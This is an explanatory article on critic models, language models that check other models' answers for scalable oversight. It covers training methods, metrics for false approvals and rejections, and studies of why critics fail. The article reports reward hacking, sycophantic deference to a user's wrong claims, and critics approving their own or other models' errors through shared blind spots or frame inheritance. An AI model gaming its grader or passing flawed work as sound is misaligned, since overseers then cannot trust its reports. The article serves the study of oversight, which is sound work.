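# Critic models: training AI systems to find errors in another model's answers

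## What a critic model is

A critic model is a language model that reads a question and an answer to it, decides whether the answer is right, and explains any errors it finds. The answer usually comes from another language model, though the same model can write the answer and critique it. Developers use critics to help people review work they would struggle to review alone, and to grade other models during training.

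Suppose someone asks a model for the average speed of a van that drives 60 kilometers to a depot at 30 km/h and returns by the same road at 60 km/h. The model answers 45 km/h, the average of the two speeds. One critic repeats that calculation, gets 45 and approves the answer. A second critic works out that the van takes two hours to reach the depot and one hour to return, so it covers 120 kilometers in three hours, which is 40 km/h. This critic rejects the answer and gives its calculation as the reason. The first critic missed the error because it checked only the arithmetic, which was correct, and not whether averaging the two speeds was the right method.

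The model that wrote the first answer is the *actor* (papers also say generator, proposer or policy). The critic's written explanation is the *critique*, and its right-or-wrong decision or score is the *verdict*. In many set-ups a *judge*, either a person or a separate model, reads the answer and the critique and makes the final decision. A *validator* checks one specific reported error by running a test, consulting a source or asking another model. In the van example, a validator could confirm the travel times and divide 120 by 3 even if it couldn't solve the problem unaided.

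A verdict can turn out in four ways:

| | Critic approves | Critic rejects |
|---|---|---|
| **Answer is right** | Correct approval | False rejection |
| **Answer is wrong** | False approval | Correct rejection |

A judge can make two kinds of error. A false approval lets a mistake through, while a false rejection wastes a reviewer's time or, in training, penalizes the actor for good work. Papers differ on which verdict counts as "positive", so a "false positive" is a false approval in some and a false rejection in others.

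A critic can also reach the right verdict but give a bad critique. It might reject the answer of 45 km/h by claiming that the van drove back at 50. The rejection is correct, but the complaint is an *invented error*, one that is not in the answer, and it would not help anyone fix the calculation. A *nitpick* is a real flaw too small to matter for the task, such as a missing space before "km/h".

### The training methods in brief

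Developers usually make a critic by training an existing language model further. The simplest method is *supervised fine-tuning*, which trains the model on example inputs paired with desired outputs. For a critic, each input is a question and an answer, and the output is a good critique of that answer. Training adjusts the model's weights (the numbers that determine its behavior) so that it becomes more likely to produce critiques like the examples.

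*Reinforcement learning* needs only a way to score whatever the model writes. The model produces a response, a grader gives it a number called the reward, and the algorithm changes the model's weights. Lambert's textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* breaks this change into two factors, the direction that would make the response more likely and a number for how good the response was. If that number is negative, the response becomes less likely.

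When the questions have an answer key, the grader can be a short program that compares the critic's verdict with the key. For qualities that no key covers, developers often train a *reward model*. People mark which of two responses they prefer, and the reward model learns to give the preferred one a higher score. Any grader makes some mistakes, and a model can raise its reward by exploiting them instead of doing the task better, which researchers call *reward hacking*.

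Three algorithms come up repeatedly in work on critics. *Proximal policy optimization* (PPO) trains a model on its own responses and their rewards. It also uses an additional network that predicts, at every token (a word or piece of a word), how much reward is still to come. PPO makes a response more likely if its reward was higher than predicted and less likely if it was lower, and it limits how far any single update can move the probabilities. Reinforcement learning researchers have long called the additional network "the critic", but unlike a critic that writes critiques, it outputs only a number at each token.

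*Group relative policy optimization* (GRPO) does without the prediction network. It takes in a group of responses to the same prompt and compares each one with the group's average:

$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \text{mean}(r_1, \dots, r_G)}{\text{std}(r_1, \dots, r_G)}$$

Here $r_i$ is the reward of response $i$, $G$ is the group size, and the advantage $A_i$ sets how much the update raises or lowers the probability of that response. If a critic writes four critiques of one answer and one earns a reward of 1 while the others earn 0, that critique gets an advantage of about 1.7 and the others about −0.6. If all four earn the same reward, no critique is favored over the others, so the model learns nothing from the rewards for that answer.

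*Direct preference optimization* (DPO) trains a model on pairs of responses to the same prompt, with the better one marked. It needs no separate reward model, and the model being trained does not have to write new responses during training. DPO raises the probability of the better response relative to the worse one, measured against a frozen copy of the starting model. PPO and GRPO often use a frozen copy too, to penalize the model for drifting too far from it.

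### Why checking may be easier than answering

A critic is often no more capable than the actor, but it can still be useful if finding an error takes less ability than avoiding one. This is the case for some problems. In a satisfiability problem, for example, the solver must find values for true-or-false variables that meet a long list of conditions, which can take an enormous search. To refute a proposed solution, a critic only has to name one condition the solution fails, which anyone can confirm in seconds.

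*Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators* (Saunders, Yeh and colleagues, 2022) puts the general argument in terms of complexity theory. P is the class of problems that a computer can solve quickly, and NP is the class whose solutions it can check quickly. Most computer scientists believe that NP is larger. If people train a model by demonstrating answers, they can teach it only what they can solve themselves, as in P. If they evaluate the model's answers instead, they can reach problems whose solutions they can check, as in NP. A critic extends the range further, because people then only have to recognize a valid critique. They accept an answer when the critic cannot produce one, which is safe only if the critic would have found a flaw if there were one.

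The argument rests on two claims, and the one about confirming errors is much easier to believe than the one about finding them. A judge or validator only has to confirm an error that someone has already pointed out, which is usually simple. The critic has to find the error, and before it can properly approve an answer, it has to rule out errors in every part of it.

*Benchmarking at the Edge of Comprehension* (Marro, Yu and colleagues, 2026) ranks models on mathematics that people may be unable to grade. It asks critics for a *witness*, which is evidence of an error that a reader can verify from a short excerpt of the answer, such as a counterexample or a faulty step in the algebra. People can often check whether one disputed step follows from the step before it, even when nobody available can certify the full 50-page proof. A verified witness shows that the answer is wrong, but an answer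 may still be wrong if these critics find no witness.

Marro and colleagues had eight language models write questions in 44 areas of mathematics, answer one another's questions and criticize the answers. They then treated the judgments of a stronger model, GPT-5.4 at a high reasoning setting, as correct. By that standard GPT-3.5 Turbo, the weakest of the eight, answered 15.7% of questions correctly, and the best model answered 98.9%. The models differed much less as critics. GPT-5.4 agreed with between 88.3% and 96.3% of each model's verdicts, and with 95.3% of GPT-3.5 Turbo's. The researchers conclude that catching errors is substantially easier than avoiding them.

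The numbers don't fully support that conclusion. GPT-5.4 is itself a model and can make the same mistake as the critic it is grading. A bigger problem is that the paper's F1 scores for the critics fit the agreement rates only if nearly all the agreed verdicts were of one kind. F1 gives no credit for one of the two kinds of agreed verdict. The sample probably consisted of critiques that reported an error. If so, the 95.3% means that GPT-3.5 Turbo was usually right when it rejected an answer. It doesn't show how many wrong answers GPT-3.5 Turbo approved, and a critic that rejected every answer in the sample would have scored about as well.

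In the same experiment, critics declared 618 answers wrong, and a panel of the remaining models unanimously upheld 566 of these complaints, so most reported errors seem to have been real. The ranking of the models as answerers also barely changed when a single model, even GPT-3.5 Turbo, replaced the human adjudicators. This is some evidence that weak judges can confirm a reported error, though with so many valid complaints, a judge that upheld every one would also have done well.

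The best evidence on false approval comes from answers that survived criticism. GPT-5.4 compared 3,779 pairs of surviving answers to the same question and found contradictions in 160 of them (4.2%). At least one answer in each contradictory pair must be wrong. The rate was 14.5% to 18.3% for pairs that included an answer by GPT-3.5 Turbo, and at most 0.4% for pairs from the four strongest models. Two answers with the same error do not contradict each other, so this test misses some false approvals.

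For some questions, checking an answer may be no easier than producing one. Saunders and colleagues give the example of how to solve climate change. Evaluating a proposal may raise complex economic questions, which may depend on predictions about the effects of climate change.

### OpenAI's summary critics of 2022

Much of the current work on critics builds on that 2022 paper from OpenAI. Saunders and colleagues were working on *scalable oversight*, the problem of giving models useful feedback on tasks that people find hard to evaluate. Researchers had already proposed that AI systems should help human evaluators, for example by debating each other while the humans watch. Saunders and colleagues tried a simpler kind of help, written critiques. They tested it on summaries of one aspect of a text, which people could still evaluate. One example in their data is a question about the setting of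 a story, in which a quiet king is called Steve. The answer given is a medieval kingdom, and the critique points out that the story is set in a video game (the king is the hero of *Minecraft*).

The team collected more than 6,000 questions and summaries on over 2,000 passages and trained models in rounds of supervised fine-tuning. A model first learned from human-written summaries. People then wrote critiques of the model's summaries, and later marked which of the model's critiques were valid and helpful. The final models learned all of these tasks together, along with a yes-or-no judgment of whether a summary had any flaw. Since the actor and the critic were the same model, any information about a mistake that was encoded in the actor should also have been available to the critic.

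To test the critiques, the researchers asked paid labelers to list every flaw they could find in a summary. Some labelers worked alone, and others saw up to eight critiques written by the model. The assisted labelers found about 50% more flaws in roughly the same time. Unassisted labelers found something to criticize in 54% of the summaries written by the model, and assisted labelers did in 78%.

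Those extra flaws might have been bad suggestions that the labelers accepted too easily. The researchers therefore had people write deliberately misleading summaries and record the flaw they had planted. Labelers found the planted flaw 27% of the time alone and 45% of the time with help. The writers of the misleading summaries judged 71% of the criticisms from assisted labelers to be valid, compared with 73% from unassisted labelers, so the extra criticisms were about as sound as the rest. However, much of the gain was in minor flaws, and the task left little room for help because people needed only about ten minutes for it. The researchers still did not know how much critics would help on work that people cannot evaluate.

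Larger models wrote more helpful critiques of their own summaries, even though their summaries were harder to criticize. But the researchers found a gap between recognizing a flaw and stating it. They had a model write two summaries and compared two ways of choosing between them. One used the model's yes-or-no judgment, and the other used its critiques, with a person rating how serious each criticized flaw was. The yes-or-no judgment picked better summaries, and its lead did not shrink in larger models. OpenAI's *AI-written critiques help humans notice flaws* (2022), a short account for the public, concluded that the models know of problems they "can't or don't articulate".

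"Know" may be too strong a word, since Saunders and colleagues suggest that a model could recognize the writing style of a labeler whose summaries tend to be poor and mark a summary down without noticing any particular flaw. The gap also varied by task. The yes-or-no judgment did better on satisfiability problems, while critiques did better on six-digit addition and reading comprehension, possibly because a program with access to the truth screened the critiques on those two tasks.

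Supervised fine-tuning also limited the model. The researchers noted that a model that learns by imitating labelers is unlikely to write a critique that no labeler would have written. For CriticGPT (2024), OpenAI added reinforcement learning and trained the model on code in which people had planted bugs.

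## Measuring whether a critic can be trusted

A straightforward way to test a critic is to give it answers already known to be right or wrong and measure its accuracy, the share of its verdicts that are correct. Accuracy is easy to compute, but it doesn't distinguish false approvals from false rejections, which do different kinds of damage.

### Why accuracy misleads

Suppose an actor writes 1,000 answers and 300 of them are wrong. Critic A is lenient and rejects 40% of the wrong answers and 2% of the right ones. Critic B is strict and rejects 80% of the wrong answers and 20% of the right ones. The last column of the table shows a program that approves every answer.

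| | Critic A | Critic B | Approve everything |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong answers rejected (of 300) | 120 | 240 | 0 |
| Right answers rejected (of 700) | 14 | 140 | 0 |
| Accuracy | 80.6% | 80.0% | 70.0% |
| Precision on errors | 89.6% | 63.2% | undefined |
| Recall on errors | 40% | 80% | 0% |
| F1 on errors | 0.55 | 0.71 | 0 |
| Macro-F1 | 0.71 | 0.78 | 0.41 |
| Matthews coefficient | 0.51 | 0.57 | 0 |

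A is slightly more accurate than B, although it misses 180 wrong answers and B misses only 60. Both critics are also only about ten percentage points more accurate than a program that flags nothing.

*Precision* on errors is the share of rejected answers that are wrong, which for A is 120 out of 134. *Recall* on errors is the share of wrong answers that the critic rejects. A's rejections are usually correct, but it misses most errors. B catches most errors, but more than a third of its rejections are mistaken. The 95.3% agreement rate that Marro and colleagues reported for GPT-3.5 Turbo was probably its precision on errors.

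Precision depends on the actor as well as the critic. If only 50 of the 1,000 answers were wrong and B rejected the same percentages as before, it would reject 40 wrong answers and 190 right ones. Its precision would fall to 17%. If half the answers were wrong, its precision would be 80%. A developer who tests a critic on a half-wrong benchmark and then uses it on a good actor should expect far more false alarms than on the benchmark.

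*F1* combines precision $P$ and recall $R$ into one number:

$$F_1 = \frac{2PR}{P+R}$$

F1 is low if either precision or recall is low. But F1 on errors gives no credit for approving right answers, so a critic that rejects too many answers can still score well when most answers are wrong. If 60% of the answers were wrong, a critic that rejected every answer would score 0.75. *Macro-F1* corrects this by computing F1 once for finding wrong answers and once for finding right ones, then averaging the two, so both classes count equally however rare one is. The critic that rejects every answer then scores 0.375.

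Macro-F1 still has no fixed score for a useless critic, because that score shifts with the mix of answers. The *Matthews correlation coefficient* corrects that. It is the correlation between the critic's verdicts and the truth:

$$\text{MCC} = \frac{R_w A_r - R_r A_w}{\sqrt{(R_w+R_r)(R_w+A_w)(R_r+A_r)(A_w+A_r)}}$$

$R_w$ and $R_r$ are the numbers of wrong and right answers that the critic rejects, and $A_w$ and $A_r$ are the numbers that it approves. A perfect critic scores 1 and one that is always mistaken scores −1. A critic whose verdicts have nothing to do with correctness scores about 0, whether it rejects 5% of the answers or 95%. (If a critic gives the same verdict every time, the formula divides by zero, and software usually reports 0.)

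B scores better than A on both measures, but neither measure accounts for how bad each kind of mistake is. B makes 120 fewer false approvals than A and 126 more false rejections, so it is the better choice only if a false approval is more than 1.05 times as bad as a false rejection. This is almost certainly true for medical advice, but it may not be true for a search in which right answers are rare and valuable.

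### Similar scores, opposite errors

The same problem occurs in critics that developers use in practice. *Verifying Agents in Rubric-Graded Environments* (Dücker, Kumar and colleagues, 2026) compares four *verifiers*, critics that check an AI agent's work against a rubric. The rubric is a list of yes-or-no criteria, such as whether a figure in a spreadsheet matches the source data. The main test set has 2,464 criteria from 24 investment-banking tasks. Two bankers judged each criterion independently and agreed 92.1% of the time, and a senior reviewer settled the disagreements. The agents' work met 66.3% of the criteria, so a verifier that always answered "met" would be 66.3% accurate without finding any faults. The researchers therefore report F1 on the unmet criteria.

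They also tested the verifiers on 396 criteria from personal-assistant tasks such as scheduling and messaging. Of these, 59.6% were unmet, so always answering "unmet" would score an F1 of 0.747, compared with 0.504 on the banking tasks. An F1 of 0.8 is therefore a much weaker result on the personal-assistant tasks than on the banking tasks.

Two of the verifiers, Archipelago and Agent-as-a-Judge, scored almost the same on the personal-assistant tasks when both ran on Gemini 3 Flash. The counts are averages over three runs:

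| | Archipelago | Agent-as-a-Judge |
|---|---|---|
| F1 on unmet criteria | 0.842 | 0.827 |
| Unmet criteria passed (of 236) | 6 | 49 |
| Met criteria failed (of 160) | 80 | 30 |

Archipelago failed half of the criteria that the agent had met, while Agent-as-a-Judge passed a fifth of the criteria that the agent had not met. These counts give similar Matthews coefficients, 0.56 for Archipelago and 0.60 for Agent-as-a-Judge, so that measure doesn't separate the two. Archipelago is probably harsher partly because it grades from a text snapshot of the files the agent leaves behind. In these tasks the evidence is often a sent message or a new calendar event, which a snapshot of files may not show.

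Changing a verifier's model can also make it stricter without clearly changing its F1. Dücker and colleagues ran their own verifier, Gandalf, on the banking tasks with two different models. Replacing Gemini 3 Flash with GPT-6.1-Sol made no clear difference to F1 (0.864 and 0.849), but false approvals fell from about 115 to 22 per run and false rejections rose from about 111 to 266. Adding a page of banking conventions to Gandalf's instructions also made it stricter, lowering precision by 0.030 and raising recall by 0.024 with no measurable change in F1. A developer who tracks only F1 could miss that either change had made the critic stricter.

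This matters most when the verdicts are used as rewards. False approvals reward failed work, while false rejections withhold reward from good work, which can slow learning. The researchers recommend reporting both kinds of error alongside F1. They did not train any agents on these verdicts, so the study doesn't show which kind does more harm.

### Putting a limit on false rejections

A user who knows which error matters more can build that into the measurement. Nie, Ye and colleagues (2026), in *One-Sided Verification Under Limited Expert Review*, consider a search for scientific results in which a model produces many candidate solutions, few of them valid, and experts review whatever the critic approves. Rejecting a valid solution might lose a discovery. The researchers therefore set a limit $\tau$ on false rejections and ask for the critic that catches the most wrong answers within it:

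$$\max \text{TNR} \quad \text{subject to} \quad \text{FNR} \le \tau$$

The true negative rate (TNR) is the share of wrong answers that the critic rejects, or recall on errors. The false negative rate (FNR) is the share of valid answers that it rejects. If the FNR limit is 5%, Critic A from the first example qualifies and Critic B does not, even though B had the better F1 and Matthews coefficient.

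The same two rates determine how much work is left for the experts. Let $p$ be the share of answers that are valid. Out of $N$ answers, the critic approves $p(1-\text{FNR})N$ valid ones and $(1-p)(1-\text{TNR})N$ wrong ones, and a person has to review them all. Dividing the total by the number of valid answers kept gives the reviews needed per valid answer:

$$1 + \frac{(1-p)(1-\text{TNR})}{p(1-\text{FNR})}$$

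If one answer in ten is valid and there is no critic, an expert reads an average of ten answers for each valid one. If a critic first filters out 5% of the valid answers and half of the wrong ones, the expert reads $1 + 0.45/0.095$, or about 5.7, for each valid answer that remains. If the critic rejects 90% of the wrong answers instead, that number falls to $1 + 0.09/0.095$, or about 1.9. When valid answers are rarer, the critic has to be much better to achieve the same result. With one valid answer in a hundred, the expert still reads about 11.4 answers per valid one if the critic rejects 90% of the wrong ones, and about 2 if it rejects 99%.

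The limit on false rejections is necessary because a critic that rejects many valid discoveries could still score well if judged only on how much review it requires. If one answer in ten is valid, a critic that rejects 99% of the wrong answers and half of the valid ones would require only 1.2 reviews per valid answer kept.

Accuracy is a poor measure here because a critic that rejected every answer would be 90% accurate. Researchers often report *AUROC* instead, which is the probability that a critic gives a randomly chosen wrong answer a higher rejection score than a randomly chosen valid one. AUROC summarizes performance across all possible cutoffs, including those that would break the limit. A critic can therefore have a good AUROC and still perform poorly at the few cutoffs anyone would use.

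Many critics output only "right" or "wrong" and have no score to set a cutoff on. One remedy is to ask the critic the same question many times, take the share of "wrong" verdicts as its score, and reject an answer when the score passes a threshold. Nie and colleagues tried this with GPT-5 mini on a set of competition mathematics called Putnam100. These are the shares of wrong answers it rejected within each limit:

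| | No false rejections | At most 5% | At most 10% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single verdict | 0% | 0% | 63.1% |
| Share of repeated verdicts | 28.5% | 58.1% | 75.4% |

The zeros mean that a single verdict rejected too many valid answers to stay within the limit, so the only permitted option was to approve everything. The same critic was useless under a 5% limit but quite useful under a 10% one. Voting helps because it allows a choice of threshold, but the gains level off with more votes. Additional votes give a better estimate of how often the critic would reject an answer, but they don't improve the critic. The researchers' own system, OSVerify, instead validates each reported error separately.

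These figures don't account for the difficulty of choosing the threshold in advance. The experiment had an answer key, but someone using a critic on new problems has to estimate its false rejection rate from a graded sample, which may need to be large. Even if the critic rejects no valid answers in the sample, the sample must contain at least 59 of them to give 95% confidence that the true rate is below 5%. If one answer in ten is valid, that means grading about 590 answers.

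### Right verdicts for wrong reasons

All of these measures depend only on the verdict. The critic that rejected 45 km/h because the van had supposedly driven back at 50 would get full credit on all of them. To find such cases, researchers need a description of the real flaw in each wrong answer.

*FindTheFlaws* (Recchia, Mangat and colleagues, 2026), presented at the AAAI conference on artificial intelligence, provides a dataset covering medicine, mathematics, science, programming, US law and the constructed language Lojban. Some of the flawed answers contain a model's own mistakes. For others, experts wrote a flawed solution or a model inserted an error on request. Experts then checked the solutions and recorded where the errors were or what was wrong. A critic gets one score for its verdicts and another for identifying the error the expert identified. A Claude model decides whether the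 two descriptions of the error match.

The best result on four of the sets was:

| | Verdict (F1) | Flaw correctly named |
|---|---|---|
| Medical questions | 0.94 | 80% |
| Graduate-level science | 0.80 | 69% |
| Mathematics | 0.87 | 87% |
| Arguments about computer programs | 0.97 | 77% |

The two columns use different scales. F1 here treats correct solutions as the positive class, while the second column is a share of all flawed solutions, including those the critic approved. A gap between the columns therefore doesn't show how often a critic rejected an answer for a bad reason. Comparing models gives better evidence. On the science questions, GPT-4o's verdicts were about as good as those of Claude Opus 4 and o3-mini, but it named the flaw less often.

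Some of the failures probably come from the descriptions rather than the critics. When the researchers gave OpenAI's o3 both the correct and the flawed solution and asked for the first error, its answer matched the expert's 79% of the time on science and 91% on mathematics, so a score of 69% on science is closer to the practical maximum than it appears.

The most direct test of whether models can spot wrong reasons behind a right verdict uses 314 arguments about computer programs, each of which classifies a program correctly but misidentifies its errors. The best model identified the flaw in 40% of the arguments, and the human baseline was 26%. Experts often disagreed about these items, so some may have no clear answer. The models tested also date from 2025 or earlier. Still, the low scores are a concern for any system that relies on a judge to notice when a critique reaches the right verdict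 for the wrong reasons.

Descriptions like these are expensive to produce. Without them, researchers can have people rate the critiques, as OpenAI did for CriticGPT, or measure whether answers improve when revised using the critiques.

### When there is no answer key

For some tasks, nobody can write an answer key. A research group choosing between two proposals does not know which would turn out better, and experts may disagree. In *TASTE*, Baig, Joren and Benton (2026) used the preferences of experienced researchers as the key and worked hard to find cases where those preferences were reliable.

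Claude Opus 4.6 wrote 135 proposals for AI safety research in response to 45 questions. Ten researchers with six months to four years of experience in the field scored the proposals from 1 to 5, with four researchers on each question. They then discussed their disagreements in pairs and revised their scores.

At first, two researchers preferred the same proposal in a pair only 53% of the time, barely better than chance. Discussion alone did not raise agreement, which was 49% afterward. Agreement reached 68% only for revised judgments in which the researcher reported strong confidence. Baig and colleagues also required a gap of at least two points between the scores, and they limited how often any one proposal could appear. This left 92 pairs, on which they estimate that other researchers agree with the label 77% of the time. On the 50 pairs where another researcher had scored both proposals,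 agreement was 83%.

Even this carefully filtered key contains a good deal of disagreement, which limits what a score on it can mean. If the labeler and the second researcher pick the better proposal equally often and make mistakes independently, agreement of 77% means that each is right about 87% of the time. A model with perfect judgment would then score only about 87%.

No model came near that. The best of the 19 tested, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5, matched 60% of the labels, and almost all the others scored within the range expected from guessing. These included Claude Opus 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6-Sol, both leading models on general agent tests. With only 92 pairs, each score is uncertain by about ten points either way, so a top score of 60% among 19 models could be partly luck. However, Fable 5 improved from 48% to 60% when allowed to reason for longer, and by a similar amount when it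 scored proposals one at a time, which suggests some real ability.

Some of the errors were systematic. Swapping the order of two proposals changed the models' stated probabilities by up to 25 percentage points. Models also put too much weight on how well a proposal answered the question that had prompted it, despite instructions not to. Fable 5 got 69% right on the 74 pairs whose proposals came from different questions, but its overall score implies that it got only about a quarter right on the 18 pairs that shared a question. Hiding the question improved models' accuracy on those 18 pairs by 17 points.

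The labels may also be hasty. A commenter on the LessWrong post about *TASTE* calculated that the researchers spent about ten minutes on each proposal, including discussion, and pointed out that Fable 5 used few tokens and had no web search. The commenter doubted that either the researchers or Fable 5 could form a considered opinion under those conditions.

Other benchmarks don't rely on preferences gathered for the test. Baig and colleagues note that some score research judgment against citation counts or the results of later experiments. Experimental results are a more reliable standard than opinions, but they exist only for proposals that someone has carried out.

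*Tampered ML* (2026) takes experiment designs from published papers, adds a methodological flaw to a copy of each, and asks models which version is sounder. In one example, a model preferred the tampered design because it followed common practice in the field. *SoundnessBench* (Ho, Liu and colleagues, 2026) reconstructs 1,099 proposals from papers submitted to a leading machine learning conference and uses the reviewers' soundness scores as labels. The models tested had a persistent optimism bias, tending to rate proposals as sounder than the reviewers had.

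## Why critics approve wrong answers

Many critics approve answers too readily. *SLMJury* (2026), a test of small language models as judges, found that roughly 60–65% of the three best judges' mistakes were false approvals. In the van example, one critic accepted 45 km/h because it checked the arithmetic and not the method. A critic might make this mistake because it cannot recognize that averaging the two speeds is wrong. It might also recognize the error but not report it because its instructions ask only about the arithmetic, or approve the answer because it sounds certain or has a physicist's name on it.

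The verdict is the same in each case, but the remedy is not. Removing the physicist's name will not help a critic that doesn't understand average speed, and a more capable critic may still keep quiet if its instructions are too narrow. A developer can try to tell the causes apart with these tests:

| Possible cause | Test | Result that points to this cause |
|---|---|---|
| The critic cannot detect the error | Ask it the question without showing the answer | It makes the same mistake |
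| It can detect the error but doesn't report it | Ask about the faulty step, or change what it has to judge | It names the error |
| It yields to wording or to the source | Keep the content fixed and change the tone or the stated author | The verdict changes |

The hidden-answer test can mislead, since a critic that cannot solve a problem may still recognize a bad step in someone else's solution. The other tests need a control, because models sometimes change their answers for no apparent reason. In *Anatomy of LLM Sycophancy*, Huang and Zhang (2026) replayed short conversations in which a user challenges a model's answer, both with and without the challenge. On some arithmetic questions, Claude Haiku 4.5 changed about a quarter of its answers even without a challenge. A test with no control would have counted those changes as yielding to the user.

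### Errors the critic cannot detect

When a critic and an actor share a gap in knowledge, the critic can approve the actor's mistake however carefully it checks. The risk is greatest when one model does both jobs. In *Verification Mirage*, Jin, Zhao and colleagues (2026) tested six small models that answer questions about medical images, such as which side of the body a finding is on. Each model answered questions from five datasets and then judged its own answers in a fresh conversation. On average, the models approved 71.0% of their wrong answers.

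To test whether the models were just lenient, the researchers had each one judge wrong answers from all six without saying which model wrote them. Every model was more likely to approve its own errors than those of other models. After adjusting for how lenient each critic was and how easily each model's errors passed, the odds of approval were 2.3 to 8.5 times as high when the critic had made the error itself. At those ratios, a critic that approved half of another model's errors would approve 70% to 90% of comparable errors of its own.

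Deference to a named author cannot explain this result, because the answers carried no author names. The models may have favored their own writing style, but the hidden-answer test suggests that they also had blind spots. When they answered the question again without seeing the wrong answer, they repeated the error or gave an answer compatible with it in 79.0% of cases.

The images also did little to help the model tell right answers from wrong ones. When the researchers swapped each image for a similar one, the model still approved 66.4% of the wrong answers it had approved before and 70.4% of the right ones. A narrower check helped. The model produced a rival answer, identified a visual detail on which the two answers differed, and looked for that detail without seeing either answer. In a first trial, this check overturned 23.9% of false approvals but also 12.1% of correct ones.

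The 71.0% figure is probably too high for other kinds of work, because in a comparison of five models, false approval rates were 22 to 34 percentage points higher on medical benchmarks than on general ones. Still, such errors are hard to remove once the actor relies on the critic's verdicts. After five rounds of self-correction, 66.9% to 96.0% of the initially wrong answers, depending on the dataset, were still wrong and still approved by the critic.

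A critic can also miss an error because it lacks the evidence to detect it. *Who Verifies the Tools?* (Jeffries, 2026) examines an AI research assistant for a historical archive. A search for documents from 1920 matched 4,772 records, but the search tool returned only 20, under the heading "Found 20 document(s)". A critic that saw only this output could not know that more than 20 records matched.

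Jeffries wrote 30 false answers about search coverage, totals and estimated page numbers, and showed each one to three models with either the incomplete tool output or a clearer description of the same result. The models approved the false answer all 90 times with the incomplete output and rejected it all 90 times with the clear one. Only the wording of the tool output differed, but the clear version also supplied facts that the other left out, so phrasing alone may not explain the change. For another 10 false answers, which confused two kinds of identification number, approvals fell only from 18 of 30 to 14 when the labels were clearer.

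### When different models share the same errors

Using a different model as the critic helps only if it makes different mistakes from the model that wrote the answer. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (Rao and Callison-Burch, 2026) compared language models with two *decision models*, which return probabilities for a fixed set of answers instead of writing text. All the models graded work such as essays and chatbot replies against rubrics, and the study compared their grades with human ratings.

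The researchers took the 84 wrong verdicts in which one decision model, Jev, was most confident, 12 from each of seven test sets. Three language models gave the same wrong verdict as Jev 96.0% of the time. If the errors were independent, they would have matched about half the time, based on how often each language model gave that verdict on other items with the same criterion and human rating. For the other decision model, Perplexity's Decider, the figure was 86.5%, against an expected 47.9%.

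These results show shared errors, but the errors may not be false approvals, because Jev and the language models graded lower on average than people did on six of the seven test sets. Several people had rated 72 of Jev's confident errors, and they disagreed with one another on 62 of them, so some of Jev's verdicts may be defensible.

Shared errors also weaken juries, in which several judges vote. *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* (2026) models the problem by giving each question its own probability $q$ that a judge gets it right:

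$$q \sim \text{Beta}\big(ps,\ (1-p)s\big), \qquad s = \frac{1}{\rho} - 1$$

Here $p$ is the average accuracy of a single judge, and $\rho$ is the correlation between judges. When $\rho$ is high, judges tend to get the same questions right and the same questions wrong. Five independent judges who are each right 80% of the time reach the right majority verdict 94% of the time. With a correlation of 0.5, that falls to 82%, only two percentage points better than a single judge. In the experiments by Rao and Callison-Burch, no jury clearly beat the best single judge.

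### Errors the critic does not report

A critic may have everything it needs to find an error and still not mention it. Jeffries tested this with 46 false answers that AI agents had written after reading incomplete tool output. Two models judged each answer, with or without the missing facts, and answered one of two questions. The table gives the share of false answers that they approved:

| Question for the critic | Tool output only | Tool output and missing facts |
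|---|---|---|
| Is the answer supported? | 96% | 61% |
| Is the answer correct? | 98% | 0% |

When critics lacked the facts, asking them whether an answer was correct, rather than whether it was supported, did not help. When they had the facts, they approved 61% of the false answers if asked about support and none if asked about correctness. They evidently could use the facts to find the errors, but often did not when asked about support. Some of those approvals may have been reasonable, since an answer can match the tool output and still be false. The fix in such cases is to change the instructions. The 0% approval rate applies only to these selected answers, and the same critics could well miss subtler errors.

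In *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2023) chose 15 famous poems that five AI assistants could all match to the right poet. They then asked the assistants to analyze each poem, but named the wrong poet in the request. The assistants often repeated the wrong name without correcting it, for instance discussing John Donne's "Song" as the work of Sylvia Plath.

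The assistants knew enough to correct the poem's attribution, but the experiment doesn't show why they didn't. They may have done only the task they were given, which was to analyze the poem, or they may have deferred to the user. Asking them to check the attribution, or presenting it as someone else's claim, would help separate the two explanations.

### Frame inheritance

In *frame inheritance*, a critic adopts the answer's assumptions and checks the answer against them rather than the question. The critic that approved 45 km/h assumed, as the answer did, that the two speeds should be averaged. A critic can make this mistake even if it would have solved the problem correctly on its own, and even if the answer is modestly worded and anonymous.

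Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026) found the pattern in *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, a study of when a critic helps a weaker judge. In their experiments, an actor model solved a problem and argued for its solution. A critic, another copy of the same model, agreed or disagreed and gave its reasons. A weaker model then judged the solution. The critic was free to agree, whereas many debate experiments assign one side to object. For comparison, the judge also ruled on solutions that the actor defended without a critic, a set-up called *consultancy*.

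The problems were 976 programming tasks and 120 logic puzzles from ARC-AGI-2, in which the solver infers a rule from example grids and applies it to a new grid. Hidden tests or an exact target grid settled whether each solution was right. The researchers used five pairs of models. In the table, the critics' false approval rates come from dividing the paper's figures for approved wrong answers by those for all wrong answers:

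| Actor and critic | Judge | Task | Wrong answers the critic approved | Gain in judge's macro-F1 over consultancy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-122B | Qwen3.5-35B | Code | 27% | 14.0 points |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | Gemini 3 Flash | Puzzles | 22% | 14.0 points |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Claude Opus 4.5 | Puzzles | 51% | 15.7 points |
| gpt-oss-120B | gpt-oss-20B | Code | 53% | 1.4 points (not significant) |
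| Qwen3.5-35B | Qwen3-4B | Code | 37% | −0.2 points (not significant) |

The researchers had Claude Opus review transcripts to find out how the models reached their verdicts. It found frame inheritance in 85–100% of the critics' false approvals. When critics gave a correct verdict, they had worked through the problem themselves in 95–100% of the reviewed cases. On the puzzles, 89–100% of the judges' false approvals also showed frame inheritance. On the programming tasks, the two weakest judges more often repeated a claim from the transcript as if they had checked it.

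In one puzzle, the judge approved an actor's grid that had 165 wrong cells. The actor described its rule as filling four quadrants with copies and mirror images of the input. The judge confirmed that the rows the actor had already checked fit the rule, but never tried the rule on one of the puzzle's examples that contradicted it.

The percentages are less certain than they look, because no person checked the labels and the reviewer came from the same model family as one of the pairs. The reviewer also used a different questionnaire for each type of verdict, so it knew which approvals were mistakes. This makes it easy to find a bad assumption that the critic should have questioned. Because each critic was a copy of an actor that had just failed the problem, some of these cases may be blind spots of the kind Jin and colleagues found. Asking the critics to solve the same problems without seeing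 the answer would show how many cases are blind spots.

### When a critic helps the judge

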